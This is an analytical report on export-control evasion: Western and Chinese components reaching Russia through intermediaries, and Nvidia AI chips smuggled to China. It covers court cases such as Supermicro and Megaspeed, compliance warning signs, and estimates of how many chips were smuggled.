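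Some of this trade is in Chinese products that Western governments never controlled. Russia used to buy static converters, which change electric current from one form to another, about equally from China and from the countries imposing controls. By 2025, China supplied 95 percent of recorded converter exports to Russia. Hong Kong, rather than mainland China, replaced Western suppliers of processors and other integrated circuits, and Risinger and Hilgenstock suspect that most of those chips are still Western products that traders have rerouted. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* found several Chinese companies offering to send even restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through Hong Kong warehouses.

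Exports of sensitive goods to Russia from Turkey, Armenia and three Central Asian countries jumped in 2022, and the economist Feodora Teti saw "a very high probability of sanctions evasion" (ifo Institute's *Russia Circumventing Sanctions via CIS Countries and Turkey* (2024)). But Risinger and Hilgenstock find little evidence that Western high-priority goods moved through the customs union on a large scale. The exception is network equipment, where exports from Sweden, the United States and Latvia account for most of the increase.

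Russia has itself obstructed the Kazakh route. In late 2025 President Putin ordered tighter checks on goods arriving through Kazakhstan, and by November up to 10 percent of Russia's imports were stuck at the border, according to *Russia's Parallel Imports of Western Goods Fall Nearly 50% in 2025* (The Moscow Times, 2026). But the economist Robin Brooks reports in *The Dark Side of China's Export Boom* (2026) that Chinese goods are again surging through Central Asia.

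### Comparing both sides' trade records

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics after the invasion, so researchers use its trading partners' records of exports to Russia, which economists call mirror statistics. Bruegel's *Russian foreign trade tracker* (2022) combines data from 38 countries that accounted for 80 percent of Russia's trade.

If both countries publish, a researcher can also compare the two records of the same trade, product by product. A shortfall on the importing side may mean that goods left one country and never reached the other. In this invented example, Germany exports electronics to Kazakhstan:

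| Step | $ million |
|---|---|
| Exports to Kazakhstan that Germany records | 100 |
| Imports to expect after adding 5 percent for freight and insurance | 105 |
| Imports from Germany that Kazakhstan records | 60 |
| Gap (105 − 60) | 45 |
| Goods that left in December and cleared customs in January | 12 |
| Goods that Kazakhstan recorded under another product code | 8 |
| Unexplained gap (45 − 12 − 8) | 25 |

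The $25 million is a reason to examine shipping papers, not an estimate of smuggling. Gaps have many innocent causes:

- Importers usually include freight and insurance in the value, while exporters usually leave them out.
- Goods may leave in one reporting period and arrive in the next.
- An exporter records where the goods are going, but an importer often records where they were made. If a German chip passes through a Turkish dealer, the buyer's country may record it as a German import.
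- The two customs services may classify the same product differently.
- Goods may sit in a free zone or bonded warehouse that one country leaves out of its import figures.
- Either country may omit small shipments or keep some data confidential, and clerks make mistakes.

The comparison can also miss diversion. If Germany and Turkey agree on how much went to Turkey, there is no gap, even if a Turkish dealer sends everything on to Russia. In such cases, researchers look at exports both to the third country and from it to Russia. *Dodging Trade Sanctions* (Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner, 2025) found that after the war began, Russia-friendly countries were 20 percentage points more likely than neutral ones to export military goods to Russia. Western exports of the same goods to those Russia-friendly countries also rose.

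Tracing goods both into a third country and on to Russia works best for small economies. The first edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) explains that Hong Kong, Turkey and the UAE import so many Western components for legitimate purposes that the share going on to Russia can't be seen in the totals. The UAE publishes no product-level figures. Researchers face similar problems when they compare Malaysian and Chinese records to look for diverted AI chips.

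### How far imports fell and recovered

Russia's recorded imports of high-priority goods fell to well under half their pre-invasion average in the spring of 2022, then partly recovered from late 2022 as China sold more. In these figures, which the tracker used in April and July 2026, imports never returned to their pre-invasion level.

The October edition changed that conclusion. Kyiv School of Economics' *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (2026) describes adding data on individual import transactions to the official statistics. The researchers now think imports in 2023 may have matched or exceeded the pre-war level before declining in 2024. They also put China's share at roughly 50 to 70 percent, lower than in the official figures.

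Hong Kong accounts for much of the revision. Its recorded exports of these goods to Russia have more than halved since the invasion, while the true volume may have roughly doubled. The gap between recorded and estimated trade is $5 billion to $6 billion for Hong Kong and $6 billion to $7 billion for China, but under $1 billion for the countries imposing controls. Freight costs could explain only a small part of this, because electronics exports in the transaction data are three to four times what Hong Kong recorded. Some of the gap could be goods that Hong Kong companies sold but that travelled directly from the mainland, which Hong Kong would not have recorded even though they reached Russia.

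The new estimate fits earlier work better. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, January 2024) found that most of the goods Russia needed for military production were reaching it through intermediaries. It estimated that imports of battlefield goods in 2023 were only 10 percent below the pre-sanctions level, according to a summary from BHRRC, a business and human rights organisation. Russia's missile output rose from about 50 a month in 2022 to about 115 by the end of 2023, according to Re: Russia's *Sanctions Review* (2024).

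The figures for later years are less certain because transaction records became less complete after 2023. Even so, microelectronics is the only category in which estimated imports have consistently exceeded their pre-war level. The controls have therefore done least to reduce imports of these chips, which the coalition gave the highest priority on its list.

China's exports to Russia reached $61 billion in the first half of 2026, over 20 percent more than a year earlier, after trade between the two countries shrank in 2025 (BOFIT's *China-Russia bilateral goods trade increased rapidly in the first half* (2026)). That total covers all goods, so it doesn't show whether military supplies also rose.

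### What Russia pays

Prices of export-controlled Chinese goods going to Russia rose by an average of 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for similar goods going elsewhere, according to a Bank of Finland study reported by The Moscow Times (2025). Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that by 2025 Russia paid about four times what China's other customers paid for high-priority goods.

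Yet they find that Russia's premium over the world price, across all its suppliers, has been below 50 percent for most of the war. The two results are compatible because the benchmarks differ. If China charges Russia $40 for a part and its other customers $10, the premium over China's usual price is 300 percent. If the average world price is $30, because Western versions cost more, the premium over that price is only 33 percent. Both estimates also depend on how the researchers treat outliers and combine very different products.

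When prices rise, the dollar value of trade recovers more than the quantity of goods. After an 87 percent price rise, $100 million buys what about $53 million bought before. The burden of higher prices also varies by product. A missile factory can easily pay four times as much for a $10 chip, but a similar premium on computer-controlled machine tools, for which Russia now has almost no source except China, costs it far more.

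### The shared list and the re-export clause

The high-priority list uses customs codes shared worldwide, so a German exporter, a Turkish bank and a customs officer can all screen for the same items. But one code can cover processors for both toys and missiles, so a match only justifies further questions.

A list also does little if the bans behind it have gaps. *The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods* (Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the EU's bans raised the cost of trading with Russia by only 19 percent, too little to stop the trade. Direct exports stopped once the EU had closed the gaps, but indirect exports continued. Stronger enforcement and pressure on intermediary countries in early 2024 then cut exports to 8 percent of their pre-war level. According to osna.fm, exports through third countries were between 13 and 24 percent of the pre-war level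 from September 2022 to January 2024, and about 6 percent in the last three months of 2024.

Since March 2024, the EU has required firms selling certain sensitive goods to buyers in most non-allied countries to include a contract term forbidding re-export to Russia, with a remedy if the buyer breaks it. The term gives the buyer a duty that local customs law does not impose. But it binds only the buyer who signs, and the seller has to discover the breach and then pursue a company that may have no assets. The requirement took effect alongside wider bans and diplomatic pressure, so its contribution to the fall in trade during 2024 is unclear.

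American manufacturers often have no contract with the firm that finally sells to Russia. Gerut reports that when Ukrainians sued Texas Instruments, AMD and Intel in Texas over components in Russian weapons, the companies replied that they had not made the sales.

### Intermediaries and banks

Western governments have also put many trading companies in Hong Kong, Turkey and the UAE on their sanctions and export control lists. In June 2024, BIS listed eight Hong Kong addresses that shell companies had used, so as to catch newly registered companies too. Hong Kong's estimated trade with Russia suggests that the listings have not stopped goods from reaching Russia through the city.

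In February 2026 the European Commission proposed activating a broader tool, which lets the EU ban exports of particular goods to a whole country suspected of sending them on to Russia. EU customs officers could enforce such a ban at their own border, but it would also cut off honest buyers in that country.

The United States had more leverage over banks, because an intermediary in Hong Kong has to be paid and its bank usually needs access to dollars. In December 2023, President Biden authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. A bank could lose its American accounts even if the trade was legal where the bank operated.

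India is the clearest case. In 2023 it typically sold Russia $1 million to $10 million a month of one group of high-priority goods, which includes electronic components and navigation equipment. Sales reached $69 million in June 2024. The US Treasury reportedly warned Indian banks in July. Sales peaked at $137 million in August, possibly because the goods had already been ordered, then fell to $7 million in September. Risinger and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the warning, and to a lesser extent to efforts by India and Russia to balance their trade.

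Other suppliers took up some of the business. Malaysia's sales of bearings, optical parts and similar goods peaked at $20 million in August 2024, then fell below $1 million a month for most of 2025, while Thailand's exports of high-priority goods reached a record $32 million in February 2025. The timing is consistent with traders moving from one country to the next, but the data do not track individual shipments. Some trade may also have continued unrecorded, since the threat of sanctions gives countries a reason to hide it.

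The threat had a less visible effect on China's prices. Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in the premium after the December 2023 order, though volumes or payment delays could have changed without affecting it. There is good evidence that pressure on banks and intermediary countries reduced some indirect trade during 2024, but much weaker evidence that the reduction lasted.

China could do more than any Western government to stop these goods because it has authority over the factories and ports. *China's Support for Russia* (Deryugina and Shepotylo, 2026) argues that the EU should make China's access to its market depend on Beijing ending military-relevant support. The EU bought about $560 billion of Chinese goods in 2025. In November 2026 China imposed new export controls on components that Russia uses in its Shahed attack drones, according to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens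 Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026). Their effect will depend on how hard Chinese customs officers search for mislabelled parts and for buyers in Central Asia who plan to resell them.

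## Tracing AI chips diverted to China

An AI server is easier to trace than the microcontrollers in a Russian drone. It can cost more than $200,000, it carries a serial number, and relatively few companies make the most advanced models. Smugglers have still moved large numbers of these servers to China, and court papers now show in some detail how. The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) reports that U.S. prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

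Much of this evidence comes from indictments and criminal complaints, which are only allegations until the defendant pleads guilty or is convicted. The authorities have proved much more in some of the main cases than in others.

| Case | What moved, or was meant to move | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper: Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million of Nvidia chips, counting failed attempts | The company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
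| Operation Gatekeeper: two other businessmen | Relabelled Nvidia chips in US warehouses | Charged by December 2025 |
| ALX Solutions, California | Tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips | Two people charged in August 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 older Nvidia chips, plus two shipments that officers stopped | Four people charged in November 2025 |
| Orders for supposed Thai buyers | Nothing, because both orders failed | Three people charged in March 2026 |
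| Luxuriate Your Life, Singapore | Dell and Supermicro servers | Three people charged in Singapore in February 2025 |
| Supermicro servers | $2.5 billion bought, of which at least $510 million went to China | Three people charged in March 2026 |
| Megaspeed, Singapore | $13.3 billion in contracts, with no public proof that hardware reached China | Under criminal investigation, and on the Entity List since November 2026 |

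### Buying chips inside the United States

A company that sells servers to another company in the United States doesn't need an export licence, so the sale doesn't trigger a BIS review of the buyer. The smugglers in Operation Gatekeeper bought chips this way and handled the export later.

Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, have admitted their part in a China-linked chip smuggling network. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes how Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified the shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million of the funding came by wire transfer from China.

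The charges against two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, remain allegations. Prosecutors say that Gong's associates used straw buyers, who claimed the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers at several US warehouses then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". The main check at this stage was the export paperwork, which described the chips as "adapters" and "contactor controllers", according to Morrison Foerster, so an officer reading only the form would have had little reason to open the box.

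Federal officers detained some of the equipment. Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company, allegedly discussed what story his firm could tell to get it back. He also allegedly agreed that the people inspecting the chips should not mention China. In all, the authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

A Chinese-owned company in the United States may not need a straw buyer. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, points out that the export rules do not prohibit selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. In October 2023, BIS tightened its controls to cover sales to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operate. But a delivery from a warehouse in California to a Chinese company's California subsidiary isn't an export, because the chips never leave the country.

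McGuire's example is Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker affiliated with Inspur, a Chinese server company that the United States put on the Entity List in 2023. Suppose Aivres buys chips for 100 servers from an American distributor, which needs no licence to sell them. Aivres would need a licence to send the finished servers to Shanghai. Until November 2026, however, it could generally send them to a Singaporean company without one, as long as that company was not headquartered in China or otherwise restricted. Aivres, an affiliate of a blacklisted company, was therefore responsible for judging whether its customer was genuine.

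The distributor could still face penalties for helping with an unlawful export. But the law gave BIS no chance to review the sale in advance, and a purchase by Aivres was not in itself evidence of smuggling.

### Naming a false end user

When chips are leaving the United States, the seller has to ask who will use them. The largest criminal case is about a false answer to that question.

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors accuse three men of diverting servers made by Supermicro, an American manufacturer. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the company. Ruei-Tsang Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker.

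Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for the company's own use. Supermicro often assembled them in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, then on to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes before they went to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege in the indictment that "massive quantities" reached China, but they give a figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went there. Some of the other $2 billion worth may also have gone to China.

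Supermicro's compliance team had to approve the sales, and the defendants allegedly gave it forged records naming Company-1 as the end user. Supermicro also audited the servers in August 2025. Prosecutors say the real servers were gone by then and the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. The defendants later prepared some of these replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers.

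Replicas can fool an inspector who counts boxes and reads stickers. But they can't run, so switching on a random sample and reading the serial numbers electronically would have been a much harder test to pass.

Liaw resigned his positions the day after his arrest and has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026). Chang was still a fugitive when the Justice Department announced the charges. Gerut reports that prosecutors did not name Supermicro itself or any other executive in the case.

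Another group tried a similar scheme as outsiders and failed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* accuses Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English of trying to buy chips from a Californian hardware company and send them to China through Thailand. According to Gerut, English ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, and 600 of them allegedly contained chips that needed a licence for China. The group allegedly faked certificates from Thai end users, but one company's compliance controls stopped the purchase, and an attempt to buy another 500 servers also failed.

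The group's own messages became evidence against it. When Kelly drafted a pitch that mentioned Chinese buyers, Zheng allegedly told him to delete every reference to China because those references would attract the US government's attention. If the allegations in both cases are true, the Thai scheme had to get past a compliance department from outside, while the Supermicro scheme had a director and a manager working on the buyer's behalf, a problem that better customer questionnaires would not have solved.

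Janford Realtor, a less convincing front company in Tampa, was nominally a property business, but it ordered AI chips and allegedly produced fake contracts with end users in Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors say it got 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Officers stopped two further shipments, the first containing ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers and the second 50 H200 chips.

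Morrison Foerster reports that ALX Solutions, a Californian company, failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore. Its owners had allegedly listed freight forwarders as the final customers and classified advanced chips as low-technology goods that seldom need a licence. Prosecutors say the scheme ran for nearly three years, from October 2022 to July 2025, before the charges. End-use checks usually take place after delivery, so a failed check can expose a smuggler, but officials may not be able to recover the chips.

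### Passing through Singapore and Malaysia

Once a shipment reaches Singapore or Malaysia, the United States depends on the local government to inspect it. The research group C4ADS (2026) used trade records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each. The failed Thai order averaged about $227,000 per server, so many of these shipments may have contained only one or two servers.

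C4ADS counted only chips that the available records explicitly mentioned, so its method would miss chips that a smuggler described as adapters. The group says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

In February 2025, a minister told Singapore's parliament that the country did not consider itself obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. The minister added that the government expected companies to take account of foreign rules that applied to their business. The same month, Singapore police raided 22 locations and arrested nine people over Nvidia-powered servers made by Dell and Supermicro, according to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

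Singapore charged three of them with fraud for allegedly lying to the suppliers about who would use the servers. The false end user was a shell company called Luxuriate Your Life. Prosecutors did not need to enforce an American rule, because deceiving a supplier is a crime in Singapore whether or not the goods needed a US licence. This approach does not work if the supplier knowingly takes part in the scheme, because the supplier has not been deceived.

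Malaysia went further with its own rule. Since 14 July 2025, exporters of high-performance American AI chips have had to obtain a permit and notify the government at least 30 days before shipping, according to Bloomberg Law's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). They must also tell the authorities if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will misuse the chips. The trade ministry said it would not tolerate "the misuse of Malaysia's jurisdiction for illicit trading activities". It presented the rule as a defence of Malaysian law, though the rule also helps to enforce American controls.

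The permit gives Malaysian customs a reason independent of US law to hold undeclared servers. It won't stop a smuggler who mislabels the crate, unless an officer opens it. Since C4ADS's shipment data end in 2025, they can't show whether the rule has reduced the traffic.

The United States has since moved its own check earlier. McGuire reports that the BIS rule of November 2026 requires licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, so BIS can now question a supposed Malaysian buyer before the chips leave. A smuggler can still invent a buyer in a country not on that list.

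### Arriving in China

The United States has few checks left once a server is in China. An Nvidia spokesperson told Gerut that diverted systems are "a recipe for failure" because the company does not service or support them. The lack of support may deter some buyers of large, complicated systems, but it matters less to a laboratory that wants a handful of chips and has good engineers.

C4ADS found such buyers in Chinese government records. Between July 2025 and January 2026, universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. They bought the chips as part of much larger contracts, from companies without evident credentials. Most of the institutions had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

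These purchases are known because the buyers left public records. Private AI companies have no comparable duty to publish what they buy, so the 56 chips are better evidence that the route exists than of how many chips pass through it.

The evidence about private companies is mostly second-hand. The House committee cites a December 2025 report by the technology publication The Information that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was developing a model on several thousand Nvidia Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200 and barred from export to China. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces that might reveal which chips it had used. No court has tested these claims.

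### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, is accused of sending Nvidia hardware to China. It is separately accused of really being a Chinese company, in which case its suppliers should have had licences even for servers that stayed in Southeast Asia. The authorities have not publicly proved either accusation. Megaspeed also sold computing power to Chinese customers, but much of that business was lawful under the rules at the time.

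The suspicion about Megaspeed's nationality starts with a change of ownership in November 2023. Citing The New York Times, McGuire writes that the company passed from a holding company owned by its then head to a newly incorporated Singaporean one. The transfer came three weeks after BIS extended its controls to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide, and four days before Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider.

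Megaspeed had no customers at the time and no experience of running data centres. It ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in assets. The Chinese technology company Alibaba then became its main customer, and Megaspeed raised billions of dollars to buy AI chips. Suppliers shipped to it without a licence because it was formally a Singaporean company.

C4ADS describes a network of ultimate owners of Megaspeed who "may have ties" to China. This doesn't establish that Megaspeed was controlled from China, but a supplier should have tried to find out whether it was before shipping billions of dollars' worth of equipment.

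Reuters has since reviewed internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. Its report, carried by AsiaOne as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), puts Megaspeed's contracts for export-controlled Nvidia hardware at US$13.3 billion (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). C4ADS puts the company's imports of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 much lower, at $4.6 billion. Both figures could be right, because some of the contracted hardware may not have been delivered.

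Some of the largest entries concern Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. One is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another is a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems. Both come to about $3.45 million a system. If the systems were similar, Apex's deposit covered nearly the full price of the equipment. A customer might pay that much simply to reserve scarce chips, but it would also mean that a Chinese company was paying for much of the hardware that Megaspeed owned.

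The records include purchases from Aivres, which McGuire calls a primary supplier. Neither Aivres nor Inspur responded to Reuters. The records do not identify the final users of the computing power, and Reuters found no evidence in them that hardware went to China.

The Commerce Department noticed Megaspeed fairly early. According to the two departments' joint statement, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for sales records. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took charge of the criminal investigation.

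These steps did not cut off Megaspeed's supply. Nvidia's list was internal, and McGuire reports that Megaspeed continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers, possibly including Aivres. BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies, including Apex, to the Entity List only on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. Licence applications to supply any of the seven face a presumption of denial.

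BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and made no finding that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. The American and Singaporean investigations are continuing, according to Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex and says Apex has never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

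Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified about the case to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them or would do so. That statement is about what Nvidia believed, not what it should have found out, and it doesn't cover chips that Nvidia's customers resold.

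Under questioning, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that he said the problem arose after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer manufacturers. Asked about companies that rent out computing power, he said it was hard to know the end users because "they're not my customers". That fairly describes how the chips are sold, but it is a weaker excuse in Megaspeed's case because Nvidia itself had certified the company.

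Huang told the senators that Nvidia had appointed a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, both new positions, and had deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. He acknowledged that some customers and countries might not accept the software. McGuire was unimpressed by the testimony, mainly because Huang did not say how many chips Megaspeed had received. He thinks Nvidia had a massive compliance failure, whether or not it knew about any diversion. On the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

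### Warning signs for a compliance officer

BIS published guidance on AI chip diversion in May 2025, and Morrison Foerster find many of its warning signs in the criminal cases. A compliance officer at a chip seller, server maker, forwarder or bank should look for these in particular:

- **The customer appeared or changed owners just after a new rule.** ALX Solutions was 20 days younger than the licence requirement it allegedly evaded, and Megaspeed changed hands three weeks after the October 2023 rules. Ask who controlled the company before the change and who controls it now, up to the last parent.
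- **The order is too big for the buyer.** A company with $5.7 million in cash can't buy billions of dollars' worth of servers without someone else's money. Find out whose it is and what they get in return.
- **The buyer has no use for the equipment.** A property company in Tampa should have to explain why it needs AI chips. A supposed data centre should be able to produce its power contract.
- **A stranger to the deal is paying.** Hao Global received more than $50 million from China, and payments from China or Hong Kong also appear in the ALX and Janford cases. A bank may see this before the seller does.
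- **The named end user is a freight forwarder, or the forwarder has instructions to repack or relabel the goods.** Few honest buyers need a new brand name on an Nvidia product.
- **The description doesn't fit the value.** A crate of "adapters" insured for several million dollars deserves a closer look, and a forwarder can compare the two without opening it.
- **A salesperson answers for the customer.** Compliance staff should contact the end user themselves and choose which servers to inspect. They should see the machines running, and report outside the sales department if a senior colleague presses them to approve the deal.
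- **A customer that one supplier has refused turns up at another.** Ask new customers whether anyone has turned them down, and ask distributors whether they still supply companies on the manufacturer's own "no sell" list.

Many honest AI companies are new, borrow heavily and rent space in someone else's data centre, so a seller whose only concern is that a customer is new or in debt should ask for documents rather than cancel the order. False labels are much harder to explain innocently. A seller that finds them should hold the shipment and call its export lawyers before questioning the customer, since a smuggler who learns of the suspicion may move the rest of the goods.

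## Estimating how many AI chips get through

Court cases cover only the smuggling that somebody noticed, so researchers have to guess at the rest to estimate the total. The fullest public estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). *Diversion and resale* estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is roughly as much computing power as the American AI company xAI had at the time. The estimate leaves out chips that stay abroad and serve Chinese customers remotely.

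Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It counted chips that had gone missing from lawful supply chains outside China, and separately estimated how many banned chips traders were selling inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then be sold in China, so the two results should roughly agree.

### Counting missing chips

For the supply side, Epoch AI built a database of allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts it knew had failed. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips. Many were Blackwells, which are much more powerful than the H100, so together the chips have the computing power of about 282,000 H100s.

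| Allegation | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed's missing chips | 111,000 |
| Aperia, a cloud company in Singapore | 10,000 |
| Nine smaller cases | About 20,000 |

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90% of the total, and no court has ruled on either. The Hao Global case, in which the company and its owner pleaded guilty, contributes only 1,776 chips. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the at least 136,000 Nvidia chips the company had imported by November 2025 and the about 86,000 that Nvidia found at its sites.

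Epoch AI therefore discounted the allegations before using them. It assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers went to China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It then treated about 80 percent of what remained as accurate, to allow for false or exaggerated reports.

The last step was to account for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI's middle assumption is that investigators and journalists had detected about 25 percent of all chip smuggling. It based this partly on research into other hidden offences, with estimated detection rates of about 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments.

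The range around that 25 percent is uncertain in the publication itself. The main text gives 10 to 80 percent, while a note gives 10 to 60 percent. The choice makes a large difference at the low end, as this calculation shows:

| Share of smuggling detected | Alleged total (282,000) divided by that share | The same after discounts (153,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
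| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The 153,000 in the last column is the sum of the middle values of Epoch AI's ranges (about 106,000 H100-equivalents for Supermicro, 55,000 for Megaspeed and 30,000 for the rest), multiplied by 0.8. This shortcut comes fairly close to the full model, which puts the supply-side total at 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the gap between 1.1 million and 530,000 is therefore due to the discounts. The rest arises because the model draws each input at random from a range, so the median of the results need not match a calculation that uses only middle values.

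The detection rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Tax evasion involves millions of people, so a detection rate of 25 percent can describe a stable pattern. But two schemes account for most of the known chip smuggling, so the true total depends heavily on whether another scheme of that size went unnoticed, which can't be determined from research on tax evasion.

### Counting sellers in China

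Traders can sell export-controlled chips openly in China, where selling them is legal. In the summer of 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that more than 70 distributors claimed to have the chips, and The New York Times reported the same of nearly 100 shops. One seller described a single order for 2,000 chips.

Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sold. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. In a middle case, 75 sellers would each sell 1,600 chips, for a total of 120,000. Some buyers arrange their own smuggling, so Epoch AI assumed that these sellers handle only about 82 percent of smuggled chips. Dividing 120,000 by 0.82 gives about 146,000 chips for the year.

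For part of 2025 it allowed for much larger sellers. The United States had stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, from April to July. The Financial Times reported that over $1 billion worth of banned chips reached China in those months, and that one seller handled almost $400 million of that.

This method gives a total of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. It requires no assumption about what the authorities detect, but it relies on what grey-market traders tell reporters. Traders may exaggerate their stock, and if one sells to another, both may report the same server.

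### Combining the two counts

Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain input to see how much the results vary. It then averaged the draws from the two methods, giving more weight to the supply-side estimate because indictments contain specific quantities.

The combined median is 660,000, which is higher than the 615,000 given by a simple average of the two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, even though the extra weight on the supply side should pull it below that average. It is higher because both methods produce a few very large results. For example, if each method were equally likely to give 2, 3 or 10, each would have a median of 3, but the average of two independent draws, one from each method, would have a median of 6.

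Averaging also narrows the range, and the combined low end of 290,000 is above the low end of either method. That would be justified if the two methods' errors were independent, but they probably aren't. Both estimates include five of the same smaller cases, and the Supermicro servers may be among the chips that the Financial Times saw on sale. No chip is counted twice, since Epoch AI averaged the two totals rather than adding them. But one mistaken report could push both totals in the same direction, so the published range is probably too narrow.

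### How independent the other estimates are

Two earlier estimates are lower, though their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, covers 2024. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds an estimate for 2025. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

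| Source | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | Uses CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk's total is larger than the sum of the first two medians because it converts chips to H100-equivalents differently. CNAS estimated about 140,000 chips, roughly a third of them older A100s, and Epoch AI converts that mixture to 103,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk counts all 140,000 as equal to H100s. With Epoch AI's conversion, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000.

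Epoch AI's total is also higher more because of the type of chip than the number. It estimates that 466,000 chips were smuggled over the two years, compared with 378,000 when it combines CNAS's estimate for 2024 with ChinaTalk's for 2025. But it assumes fewer A100s in 2024 and more Blackwells in 2025, when it thinks Blackwells made up about half of the smuggled chips.

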